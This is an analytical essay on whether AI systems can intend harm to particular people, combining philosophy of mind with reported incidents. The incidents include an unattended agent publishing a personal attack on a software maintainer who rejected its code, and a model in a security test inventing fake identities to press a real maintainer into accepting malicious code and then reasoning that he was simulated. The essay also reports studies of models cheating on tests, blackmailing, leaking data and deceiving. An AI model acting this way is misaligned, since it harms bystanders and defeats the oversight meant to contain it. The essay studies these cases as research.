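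*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) distinguishes two senses of "conscious". A state is *access* conscious if other parts of the mind, such as memory and reasoning, can use what it contains. It is *phenomenally* conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. A robot that plans its route from what its cameras recorded about Ann has access consciousness, or something close to it. The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, which is what "conscious" means from here on.

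### Searle and the real motive

The American philosopher John Searle reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. In a passage reproduced in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, he wrote that computers rising up and killing us by themselves is "not a real danger", because they have no motivation or agency. He accepted that a computer can fly an aeroplane or win at chess without being conscious, but argued that if we fear a malicious machine, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real", and that real motivation requires consciousness.

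This draws on Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People pass in questions, he follows the rules, and his answers convince them that someone inside speaks Chinese, though he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

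Searle's *Connection Principle* requires only that a mental state could in principle become conscious, not that it always is. While asleep, the heir still intends to poison his uncle. Searle based the principle on the fact that we always think of things under some aspect. Oedipus wanted to kill an insolent stranger on the road but did not want to kill his father, although they were the same man. Searle held that no outside description of a man's neurons or behaviour could settle which of these he wanted. He concluded that an unconscious desire has its particular aspect only because it can give rise to conscious thoughts. If that is right, a machine that could never be conscious might have states that made it chase Ann, but none of them would be a wish for *her* death rather than the death of whoever was on duty.

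This is a serious argument, but it sets a higher standard than we usually apply. If Bob takes over Ann's shift and the robot goes after Bob, we have good evidence about which aspect mattered to it. Searle would say that this is only evidence, and that there will always be some pair of descriptions that no test can separate. But that is also true of the heir. If no test could separate two descriptions of what the robot is after, it is hard to see what a court, or Ann, would lose by leaving open which one is right.

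In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore complain that Searle never explains what consciousness contributes. As they read him, he can't think of anything else that would distinguish real mental states from imitations, and they ask why the distinguishing feature shouldn't be relative humidity. They also doubt that an unconscious state can always become conscious and remain the same state. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you can often guess its first letter and number of syllables, but you can't say it until it comes to you. The conscious state has very different effects from the unconscious one, and if a mental state's effects partly determine what kind of state it is, the two may be different states. In *The Connection Principle and the classificatory scheme of reality*, González Castán (1999) also concludes that Searle has no coherent picture of unconscious mental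 states.

One can reject Searle's principle and still doubt that a robot has a mind or can form intentions. Fodor and Lepore are defending the unconscious processes that psychologists attribute to people, who are conscious much of the time. If a robot that was never conscious had a mind, it would be what they call an "intentional zombie", a creature that has beliefs and desires but could never have a conscious state. They find it plausible, at first sight, that no such creature can exist.

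Searle's conclusion about danger is much weaker. A contributor to Oxford University Press's blog argued that it fails even if the Chinese room argument succeeds. If the man in the room were following rules for steering a drone, the fact that he didn't understand the symbols would not protect anyone. Bostrom's argument also doesn't depend on malice. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, similarly complained that Searle's review barely engages with Bostrom's ideas.

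### Intention as a job

Functionalists identify intentions, like desires, by what they do. Fodor and Lepore agree that if you believe something, you tend to act as though it were true, and if you desire it, you tend to act to make it true. Suppose a robot contains a state that represents Ann as dead. If the state is a belief, the robot will stop looking for her, but if it is a desire, the robot will keep looking until she is dead. But Fodor and Lepore do not think that a state's effects also determine what it is about, so something else has to link it to Ann, such as the robot's cameras having followed her for a week.

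Semler argues that none of the states an intentional action needs has to be conscious. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. If getting what we want causes pleasure, then that pleasure is not the desire itself, though some philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure. Semler also argues that if an intention is a plan, as Bratman thought, it does not have to be felt.

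The examples do not prove that intent can exist without consciousness, because everyone in them is conscious. Searle could accept them all, since the teacher *could* become aware of wanting the marker. But they do show that the feeling, when there is one, does little to explain the action. Anyone who thinks intent requires consciousness must then explain why a robot would lack an intention even if it had a state that did everything else an intention does. Searle's point about aspects is the best attempt, but the shift-change test weakens it considerably. On the question of intent, the functionalist has the stronger argument, though not a proof.

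In "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein considered whether language models have beliefs and desires. They argued that the models meet the main conditions of each leading theory of mental representation. Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they judged the evidence for these inconclusive. They were writing about chatbots, and an agent that pursues a task for hours gives an investigator far more behaviour to examine, although much of the stability of that behaviour may come from the agent's prompt and notes.

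Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for calling something inside a language model a belief. It should usually be accurate, fit with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects, and be used by the model. The last is the most important in Ann's case. A probe might find that a robot's activity carries the information that a fall would kill her, as a tree's rings carry information about droughts, but unless the robot's choices depend on that information, it is not a belief the robot acts on. David Chalmers, in "Propositional Interpretability in AI" (2025), wanted to go further and build systems that log an AI's beliefs and desires over time. Such a log would be close to what a murder trial needs, but nobody can yet produce one. None of these proposals requires first deciding whether the system is conscious.

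### Who could be blamed

The case for requiring consciousness is stronger when the question is blame. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, says that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and tell right from wrong, and he argues that both abilities presuppose consciousness. If choosing requires consciousness, so would a planned killing, and his argument therefore also bears on intention. But the reason he gives concerns accountability, since he says praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame. He also separates agency from moral agency. A dog performs acts even though it can't deliberate about reasons, whereas a tree growing leaves isn't performing an act. Something could therefore act on purpose without being open to blame, as on Dennett's account.

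In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) imagines creatures that behave exactly as we do but feel nothing. They give to charity, and they betray and assault people, without guilt or empathy. She argues that they could not be moral agents and that algorithms can't be either. If a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, it is doubtful that the zombie moves *for the reason she gave*, since it has never felt pain. An algorithm's values are at most items on a list with numbers attached. Véliz thinks an algorithm can't act from ill will because it feels none.

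Some of what she says about algorithms is out of date. In 2021 she could write that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and that one can only program it. A user can now change what a language model does by pointing out, in ordinary words, that a plan would hurt someone. Her deeper claim, that reasons have to *matter* to whoever acts on them, does not depend on this, but it is a claim about moral understanding. Her argument gives less support to her passing remark that algorithms have no desires or intentions. Her own example of psychopaths suggests that someone can form intentions without moral understanding. She cites them to show that an intelligent person may fail to appreciate morality because the moral emotions are missing, but nobody doubts that a psychopath who plans a murder intends it, however much or little they are to blame.

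Semler replies that moral understanding doesn't need feeling either. We know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what its pain is like, and a man who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters morally. She imagines a zombie that has harmed somebody, can explain why this was wrong and offers compensation, and she asks what else it would need to be responsible. Véliz's answer is that the octopus's defender has at least felt *some* pain. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so her claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative. The philosopher Neil Levy similarly holds that responsibility needs only access consciousness, and Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, argues against him. This dispute remains open, unlike the one about hatred.

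Véliz also makes the practical argument that if we blame algorithms, the people who built and deployed them may escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about whom we prosecute, but it isn't evidence about what was going on in the robot. Blaming the robot also need not excuse anyone, since courts often convict several people of the same killing.

### Freedom, and agents without minds

In her 2006 paper *Computer systems*, Deborah Johnson reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that hardly involves consciousness. She adopts the traditional account of action, in which an agent's inner state causes its body to move, and the movement affects somebody who can be helped or harmed. She grants that computers do all this, but says they lack mental states and, in particular, an "intending to act". John and Jack might have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and both have a gun within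 reach, yet only John shoots her. For Johnson, the difference is that John formed an intending to act, which came from his freedom.

If she is right, no computer can intend to kill anyone, whether or not it is conscious. But her argument is weak. She calls human freedom mysterious and says we have no way of knowing whether a computer's unpredictability resembles it. That would justify saying we don't know whether computers can have intendings, but she concludes that they never can. Bratman can also describe the difference between John and Jack without appealing to anything mysterious, since John has settled on a plan and Jack has not.

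Johnson is more convincing about responsibility. When a child steps on a land mine years after a war, neither the designer nor the soldier who laid it meant to kill that child, but their purposes explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She holds that computers are likewise morally significant because people's purposes are built into them. She extends this to a program that learns to break into other computers in ways its designer couldn't have predicted. The designer and the user took a risk and are responsible for it. Whoever sent out a robot that killed Ann would be responsible in the same way. But their responsibility wouldn't show that the robot had no aim of its own, just as a zookeeper's negligence doesn't show that an escaped tiger wasn't hunting.

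Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, by contrast, call some artificial systems moral agents in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). A system qualifies if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. If its actions cause moral good or evil, it is *accountable* for them, which means only that it is their source. *Responsibility* also requires the right mental states, which Floridi and Sanders do not claim these systems have. They call this approach "mind-less morality". We might correct, disconnect or delete such an agent, much as we would put down a dangerous dog.

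Floridi and Sanders deliberately leave intentions out of their account, so their paper does not show that machines have them. Nor does it show that machines can be guilty, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that they can. A robot that killed Ann by accident while learning a new route could be accountable in their sense. Véliz objects that there is no point in identifying a moral agent that we can't hold responsible. An engineer can find out which system to switch off without calling it a moral agent, so the need to know that does not answer the objection.

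### What ordinary people say

Philosophers often assume that most people would find it absurd to attribute a guilty mind to a robot. Stuart and Kneer tested this assumption in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) with 513 people in the United States. Each read a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot able to make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season followed and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill.

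When the story said that Jarvis knew, people agreed that the robot knew, on the whole about as strongly as they did for the employee or the company. They judged its action about as wrong as the employee's or the company's. They were less willing to say that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the water, and the average answer was below the middle of the scale for all three. Stuart and Kneer then offered weaker descriptions, including that the robot "knew" (in inverted commas) and that it merely "had information". If people had been speaking loosely, they should have preferred these for the robot, but they didn't.

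*Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, by Kneer and Stuart, reports a companion experiment with 347 people that varied the robot's mental abilities. Every version of the robot knew of a 20% risk of pollution. The simplest had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "human health". The second had the missing concepts and could also form and test ideas about what people think and feel. The most advanced also had something like emotions, which it learned by, for example, associating distress with a low battery. People thought the second robot much more reckless than the first and blamed it more. Adding emotions made no further difference. Kneer and Stuart attribute the increase to the robot's understanding of other minds, but it gained the new concepts at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

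So ordinary people do not seem to share Véliz's view that a guilty mind must be able to feel. They also judged the company that owned the robot less reckless when the robot was more sophisticated, which somewhat supports her fear that blame will shift away from people.

These answers don't settle what mental states a robot has. The stories stated that Jarvis knew, so the experiments measured whether participants would accept a statement they couldn't check. Stuart and Kneer themselves suspect that people rightly see that a robot pursues goals and then wrongly infer that it has a mind. The answers also seem to have depended on something other than the robot's state. When people fell ill, participants credited the robot with less knowledge than the human, but when rain prevented the harm, they credited both with about the same. They also blamed the knowing robot less when it had done harm than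 when it had not. Rain that falls after a decision can't change what the robot knew when it decided. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when somebody has been hurt, people look for a human to hold responsible.

### Desperation in a language model

The emotions in Kneer and Stuart's story were invented, but researchers have since found something comparable in a real system. In April 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team published "Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model", a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt particular emotions, and recorded the patterns of internal activity that accompanied each emotion. They then looked for the same patterns in other settings.

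In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a programming task it could not complete honestly. The pattern for desperation grew stronger as its attempts failed. When the researchers artificially strengthened this pattern, the model cheated on the tests more often, and when they strengthened the pattern for calm, it cheated less. Strengthening desperation also made the model more likely to blackmail a fictional executive in another experiment. The patterns therefore influence what the model does. Sometimes the added desperation led to cheating while the model's written reasoning still sounded calm, so the tone of a robot's explanation would be a poor guide to its state.

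The team did not conclude that the model feels desperate. A functionalist might say that a state that arises after repeated failure and leads to reckless shortcuts is already a simple kind of desperation. Véliz would say that nobody has shown desperation until they show that the state hurts. The experiment can't settle this, because both would expect the same behaviour, and there is no agreed test for experience in a machine. An investigator could still study intent without such a test, by weakening the desperation in a robot that was hunting Ann to see whether it gave up, and then checking whether it had been hunting her in particular.

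The patterns also do not persist as a mood, as a grudge does. They mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, and that emotion may belong to a character in a story. A robot built on such a model might have something like anger at Ann while reading her latest complaint and nothing like it a minute later. If it was still following her the next day, that would more likely be because of a line in its notes.

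## What have AI systems done against particular people without being told to?

In February 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on a man who had rejected its work. In July another agent invented several people to pressure a stranger. Neither agent was trying to kill anyone, but nobody had ordered either act and each affected a particular person, so both cases can be tested against the conditions for intent. The questions are whether the agent had a goal, whether the person was a means or an obstacle to it, whether someone else would have served equally well, and where the motive came from.

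### The agent that answered back

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun sent the project a small change meant to make some of its code run faster. Rathbun was a language-model agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave such agents working unattended. Shambaugh rejected the change because the maintainers wanted a human to answer for every contribution and had reserved this task for newcomers learning to contribute.

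The agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and published a blog post called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and of hypocrisy because he had made similar speed improvements himself. It then linked to the post from the closed request and told him to judge the code, "not the coder". After people objected, the agent apologised in another post, admitted that it had crossed a line and promised to read projects' rules more carefully. It kept submitting code to other projects.

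Shambaugh described all this on his blog, in "An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me". He thought the agent was trying to bully its way into the software by damaging his reputation. At the time, he did not know whether a person had told the agent to write the post about him.

About a week later the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and denied having ordered the post or read it before it appeared. Most of the operator's messages to the agent had been a few words long. After the row began, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator also released the agent's personality file, which had the same name, SOUL.md, as the file on the simulated island. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions,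 not to back down when it was right, not to let anyone bully it, and not to be an asshole. The operator was unsure how some of the lines had got there, since agents of this kind can edit their own files.

Nobody can fully check this account. Shambaugh thought the agent had most likely acted without instructions, though he did not rule out that the operator had directed the attack. The agent had been active day and night for more than two days around the time of the post, which suggests that nobody was supervising each step.

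If the operator told the truth, the agent plausibly had the goal of getting its code accepted. Shambaugh would then have been an obstacle, and harming his reputation a way to get past him, as Ann's death was for the robot whose switch she guarded. But an agent that had given up on the code and was only responding to a slight could have written the same post. An investigator could have tested which explanation was right by telling the agent that another maintainer had already accepted its change, then watching whether it still published the post. Nobody did this, and it would be hard to do now because the operator had used several models from different companies.

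The agent would probably have written a similar post about any other maintainer who got in its way by closing the request. But it collected facts about Shambaugh's history and based its accusations on them, which is closer to targeting an individual than to attacking anyone who fits a profile.

The source of the motive is less clear. The personality file generally inclined the agent to push back, but it didn't mention Shambaugh or suggest looking into anybody's past. The agent chose him and the method. It probably drew the method from its models' training text, which contains many indignant posts about people who reject others' work. Nobody seems to have wanted this particular result, though the operator had made something like it more likely. There is little evidence that the agent had a lasting purpose of its own. It dropped the quarrel once people criticised it, and its apology may have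 been as much a product of the surrounding text as the attack was.

### Invented people in a security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures what new models could do for an attacker by setting them security challenges on simulated computer networks. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of the agents it was testing took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models and counts 19 such actions across ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs.

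In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

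AISI had made such behaviour easier than it would be in ordinary use by deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It also had not told them to leave the internet or its users alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. But in some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

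The agent was trying to retrieve a hidden piece of data, as the testers had asked. The maintainer was a means to that goal because the agent's chosen route required his approval. The agent would have had no reason to use fake identities if he had already approved the code, so it intended the deception. Any harm to the project's other users would have been a side effect.

Järviniemi and colleagues, who investigated the incident for AISI, report that Mythos 5 found the maintainer by searching for projects whose descriptions matched the theme of the exercise. Another maintainer of a project with a suitable name would have done as well. The agent studied him only because he was useful, and nothing suggests that it wanted him to suffer.

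AISI attributed the deception to persistence. The agent kept looking for ways to complete its task, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. The testers therefore set the final goal, while the agent supplied the instrumental one. A hired burglar is in much the same position if he decides on his own to lie to a neighbour to get a key.

### Did it know that the maintainer was real?

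During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it believed this, it meant to deceive a fictional character and reached a real man by mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to find out how much the mistake mattered.

On long tasks, a language model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed words that made the people in it sound fictional. They also added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that an attack would have real consequences. A simulator produced the results of the model's subsequent actions, so nobody was at risk this time.

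About four clarifications were enough for Mythos 5 to acknowledge more often than not, when the investigators asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. When the investigators also added a section that explicitly forbade the attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

The prohibition had a large effect, while the facts about the victim had none. This suggests that the model's choice depended very little on whether the maintainer was real. The model is partly excused because the summary still listed the attack among the next steps, which made it look like the model's own plan. But learning that the victim is a real bystander is a very good reason to reconsider a plan, and following his own notes would hardly excuse a person who ignored it.

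The model frequently inferred that the maintainer was an AI because his project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. It also argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it, because the only solution it could see involved him. Every clearly invalid argument the investigators found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. As the attack proceeded, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated. Yet when another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in those 25 runs, it judged that the evidence in 18 of them suggested he was not simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and think the most likely motive was to complete the task.

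Anthropic had reached a similar diagnosis in September 2026 for four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. One of them involved Mythos 5. In July the company had said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed, and identified two problems. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify its actions. The other was *recklessness*, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could lead to harm.

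The best evidence for the bias came when Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output that the original had seen, one piece at a time and without the preceding work. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. They had the same abilities as the original but no attack to justify. During the incident, the original had several times responded to signs of a real system by noting that its next step would work whether or not the system was real. In reruns, it stopped only once Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic found no sign in these incidents that any model had a goal beyond its assigned task. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct in the AISI incident "a severe form of dishonesty".

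Under the Model Penal Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not. A defendant who sincerely believed that the maintainer was a fictional character would therefore not count as knowing that the maintainer was real, however foolish the belief. This rule is hard to apply to Mythos 5, because its answers varied with how and when someone asked. Recklessness, a lower grade of fault in the Code, seems to fit better. In its general assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that its analyses of the model's internal activity indicated awareness that its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them.

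### Was it only one model?

AISI then built 100 simulated security challenges and ran eight models on them to see how often each would attack somebody outside the task. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it stopped before trying.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
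|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

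GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but the last column shows that GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack looked too difficult. Its score therefore doesn't mean it was unwilling to attack, and a more capable model with the same priorities might well go through with an attack.

The newer Claude models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that they were being tested in far more runs than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2%. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. Astra's score is also doubtful, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. An agent that correctly believes it is in a simulation may not intend to hurt anyone, although Astra still broke the limits of its task.

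### Harm in ordinary offices

Security challenges invite a model to think like an attacker. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, January 2026) looked instead for harmful choices in ordinary work, where nobody asks for anything harmful.

Language models wrote the scenarios in stages. Each scenario combined a possible motive, such as saving effort or avoiding shutdown, with a kind of harm, such as deception or blackmail. An automated check discarded any that were repetitive, unrealistic or not fully innocent, which left 1,396 of 2,500. Every scenario was meant to offer at least one harmless way to deal with the problem. The agent read workplace messages and logs and could use its tools up to ten times. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had done the harmful thing.

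In one example, an AI system called Lyra summarises patient records at an overcrowded hospital. Another ambulance is on its way, and a doctor wants the next summary quickly. Lyra could keep working through the records or send them to an outside service that would process them faster, but sending them would expose the patients' private information.

The 21 agents chose the harmful action in 20.9% of scenarios on average, ranging from 10.7% for Claude 4.5 to 25.6% for a small model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Agents disclosed sensitive data in 41.5% of the scenarios designed to tempt them to do so and deceived someone in 37.0%, but blackmailed someone in only 0.3%. They also chose harm more often to save effort (26.0%) than to resist being shut down (15.8%).

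The low figure for blackmail contrasts with experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, in which several models blackmailed a fictional executive in most runs. Anthropic designed its scenario to leave the models few other options. The difference suggests that models seldom choose the most obviously vicious act when an easier one is available, though the studies also differ in other ways.

People who checked 60 of the results agreed with the automated judge 95% of the time on whether the agent had done harm. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the scenarios were designed to offer a harmful option, so 20.9% is not an estimate of how often agents do harm at work.

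Chen and colleagues call this misalignment "intrinsic" because no malicious instruction or technical fault explains it. Psychologists use the word in a stronger sense, for things done for their own sake, which doesn't fit an agent that leaks records to save time. In 16 of the 20 harmful runs that the researchers read closely, the agent recognised the competing considerations but put something like speed or convenience ahead of safety. The loss of privacy for Lyra's patients is a side effect. They are neither targets nor obstacles, and any other patients in the queue would have lost their privacy in the same way. The study is therefore good evidence that agents sometimes disregard people, but very weak evidence that they turn against anyone in particular.

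The researchers also described a situation to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and asked it to choose between a harmless action and a harmful one. It chose the harmful one 13.5% of the time, but did harm 20% of the time when it had to act in the full scenario. A model's answers about what it would do may therefore make it look safer than it is, which is also relevant to Mythos 5.

### Was it only playing a part?

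In other simulated tests that Anthropic ran in 2025, many models let a fictional executive die when he was about to replace them. Critics often object that a language model in such a test is only continuing a story. They argue that it was trained on thousands of stories about machines that turn on their makers, and it writes what the machine in this one would do.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gave the best-known version of this view in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023), using the game of twenty questions as an example. Unlike a human player, a language model may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers, but rerunning that step may produce a different object that fits equally well. In the same way, they argue, a model that writes like someone who fears death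 need not have any fear, because it is playing a character and could have continued as a different one.

Rathbun's behavior fits this account well. Its file described a brilliant programmer who never backs down, and it wrote what such a programmer might write after a rejection. Chen and colleagues saw a similar but milder effect. GPT-4.1 did harm in 25.75% of scenarios when they described it as risk-tolerant, and in 17% when they described it as risk-averse. Mythos 5's claim that the exercise had to be solvable also fits a puzzle or an adventure story better than it fits the internet.

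The objection is less convincing when it is used to explain everything. If Mythos 5 was following a story, 16 changes to the story, all of them making the victim real, should have affected what came next. One could reply that the character was a reckless hacker who wouldn't care, but a reckless system would behave the same way, so it's no longer clear what the idea of a character adds. Some of a model's dispositions also seem to persist from one role to another. On the simulated island, for example, Claude's agents were about as inventive without the file that called them curious.

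It is also uncertain whose intention it would be. It could belong to the model, the character the model plays, or the whole deployed system, including its files and tools. In "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025), David Chalmers considered the related question of what a user is talking to. He doubted that it is the model itself, since one model takes part in a vast number of unrelated conversations at once. He preferred something closer to a particular run of the model, unified by a single conversation.

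The two cases support him. While one copy of Mythos 5 was inventing people to deceive a maintainer, other copies were working on the same challenge without harming anyone. So it is more natural to say that one run of the model had a plan against the maintainer, and that the model as a whole had only a tendency. Several models took turns running Rathbun, and only a set of files lasted throughout. If anything intended to damage Shambaugh's reputation, it was the deployed system, and the operator could have ended that intention by deleting a folder. A character can intend to kill, as Hamlet intends to kill Claudius, but it can affect a real person only through a system that acts in its name.

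One reply to the objection is that the person affected is real either way. Shambaugh had to answer a public attack under his own name, and the maintainer in the AISI case had to deal with fictitious strangers. Shanahan and his co-authors accept this, and warn that a system that merely plays at wanting to survive could do as much harm as a person whose life is in danger. This is a good reason to take the behaviour seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone intended the harm, because accidents harm real people too.

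A stronger reply is that someone playing a part can still intend what he does. Suppose an actor's script tells him to shoot a colleague. If he knows the gun is loaded with live rounds and fires anyway, he intends to shoot her, even though his motive came from the script. His intention depends on what he believes he is doing, so he would not intend to shoot her if he thought the gun was a prop. Likewise, Mythos 5 would have meant to deceive a real man only if it believed the man was real, and it gave different answers about that depending on when the investigators asked.

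## Why have many researchers called the question premature, and does that judgement hold?

A panel of AI researchers once wrote that no machine had long-term goals and intent of its own, and that none was likely to soon. Ten years later, Mythos 5 invented people to deceive a software maintainer. Many other researchers agreed with the panel, and some still do. Those who call the question premature may mean that machines lack the necessary abilities, that they lack any motive, that nobody can define machine intent well enough to study it, or that the subject draws attention away from people who use machines to kill. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some have held up better than others.

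### From Asilomar to Mars

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members met for three days at Asilomar, California, in 2009. In a summary published that year, they reported overall scepticism that machines would design ever more intelligent machines in an "intelligence explosion", or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do, and thought some of the work should start before the danger was in sight. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion.

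Andrew Ng was more dismissive in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that killer robots might exist in the far future, but he saw nothing productive to do about them yet. Stuart Russell later replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Unlike overpopulation, which would build up slowly, the lack of air would have to be solved before anyone landed.

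Horvitz's panel also led indirectly to the best-known statement about machine intent. Its questions proved too large for one study, so he proposed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford accepted in 2014. AI100 recruits a new panel of experts every five years. The first panel had 17 members and reported in September 2016. It found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It wrote, "No machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent have been developed", and added that such machines were unlikely in the near future.

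The first part of that statement was a finding about 2016, and the second was a forecast. People who cite it tend to treat the two as one claim. In the overview of its report, AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), the panel made the bolder claim that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". It gave no argument there for the impossibility. The report covered life in a typical North American city up to 2030, so its forecasts extend only a few more years. According to AI100's *2021 Study Panel Report* (2021), the first report influenced discussions on government advisory boards in several countries.

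Lawyers were having a similar argument. In "Robot Criminals" (2019), the legal scholar Ying Hu discussed whether it was premature to consider criminal liability for robots. She argued that such liability could make sense for a robot that makes moral decisions, acts on them, and can communicate its reasons. Her claim is conditional, so it can be true even if no such robot exists. Anyone who calls it premature must therefore mean that working it out now is a poor use of time.

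By 2021 the second AI100 panel was more worried about people than about machines. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI's promises and perils* summarised the panel's message as a need to attend to everyday uses of AI and to how people were abusing it. The panel thought one of the most pressing dangers was treating AI as a cure for everything when it was only a tool.

The third panel reported on 10 November 2026. Its chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, said that powerful general-purpose AI tools had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021 (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The 2016 panel had found no general-purpose AI. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the new panel's twelve main conclusions. One is that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are now emerging. Another is that, in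 cybersecurity, people may abuse AI and powerful AI systems might themselves cause harm. None of the twelve repeats or withdraws the 2016 statement about goals and intent. The panel also concluded that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be today. That is a reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction, including forecasts that machine intent will soon arrive.

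### How many researchers think so?

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much wider group than the panels of a few eminent people. It included 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, although many questions went to only some of them. One question described Russell's worry about machines that pursue a badly chosen goal too well. About 54% of those who answered called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. So a researcher can believe that a danger is serious and still put off working on it.

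Respondents also rated how likely the best AI systems of 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. About 82% thought the systems were likely to find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median respondent gave only one trait, "takes actions to attain power", less than an even chance. On a separate question, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. These answers show what researchers expected in 2023, but they are not evidence that any machine seeks power or that none will.

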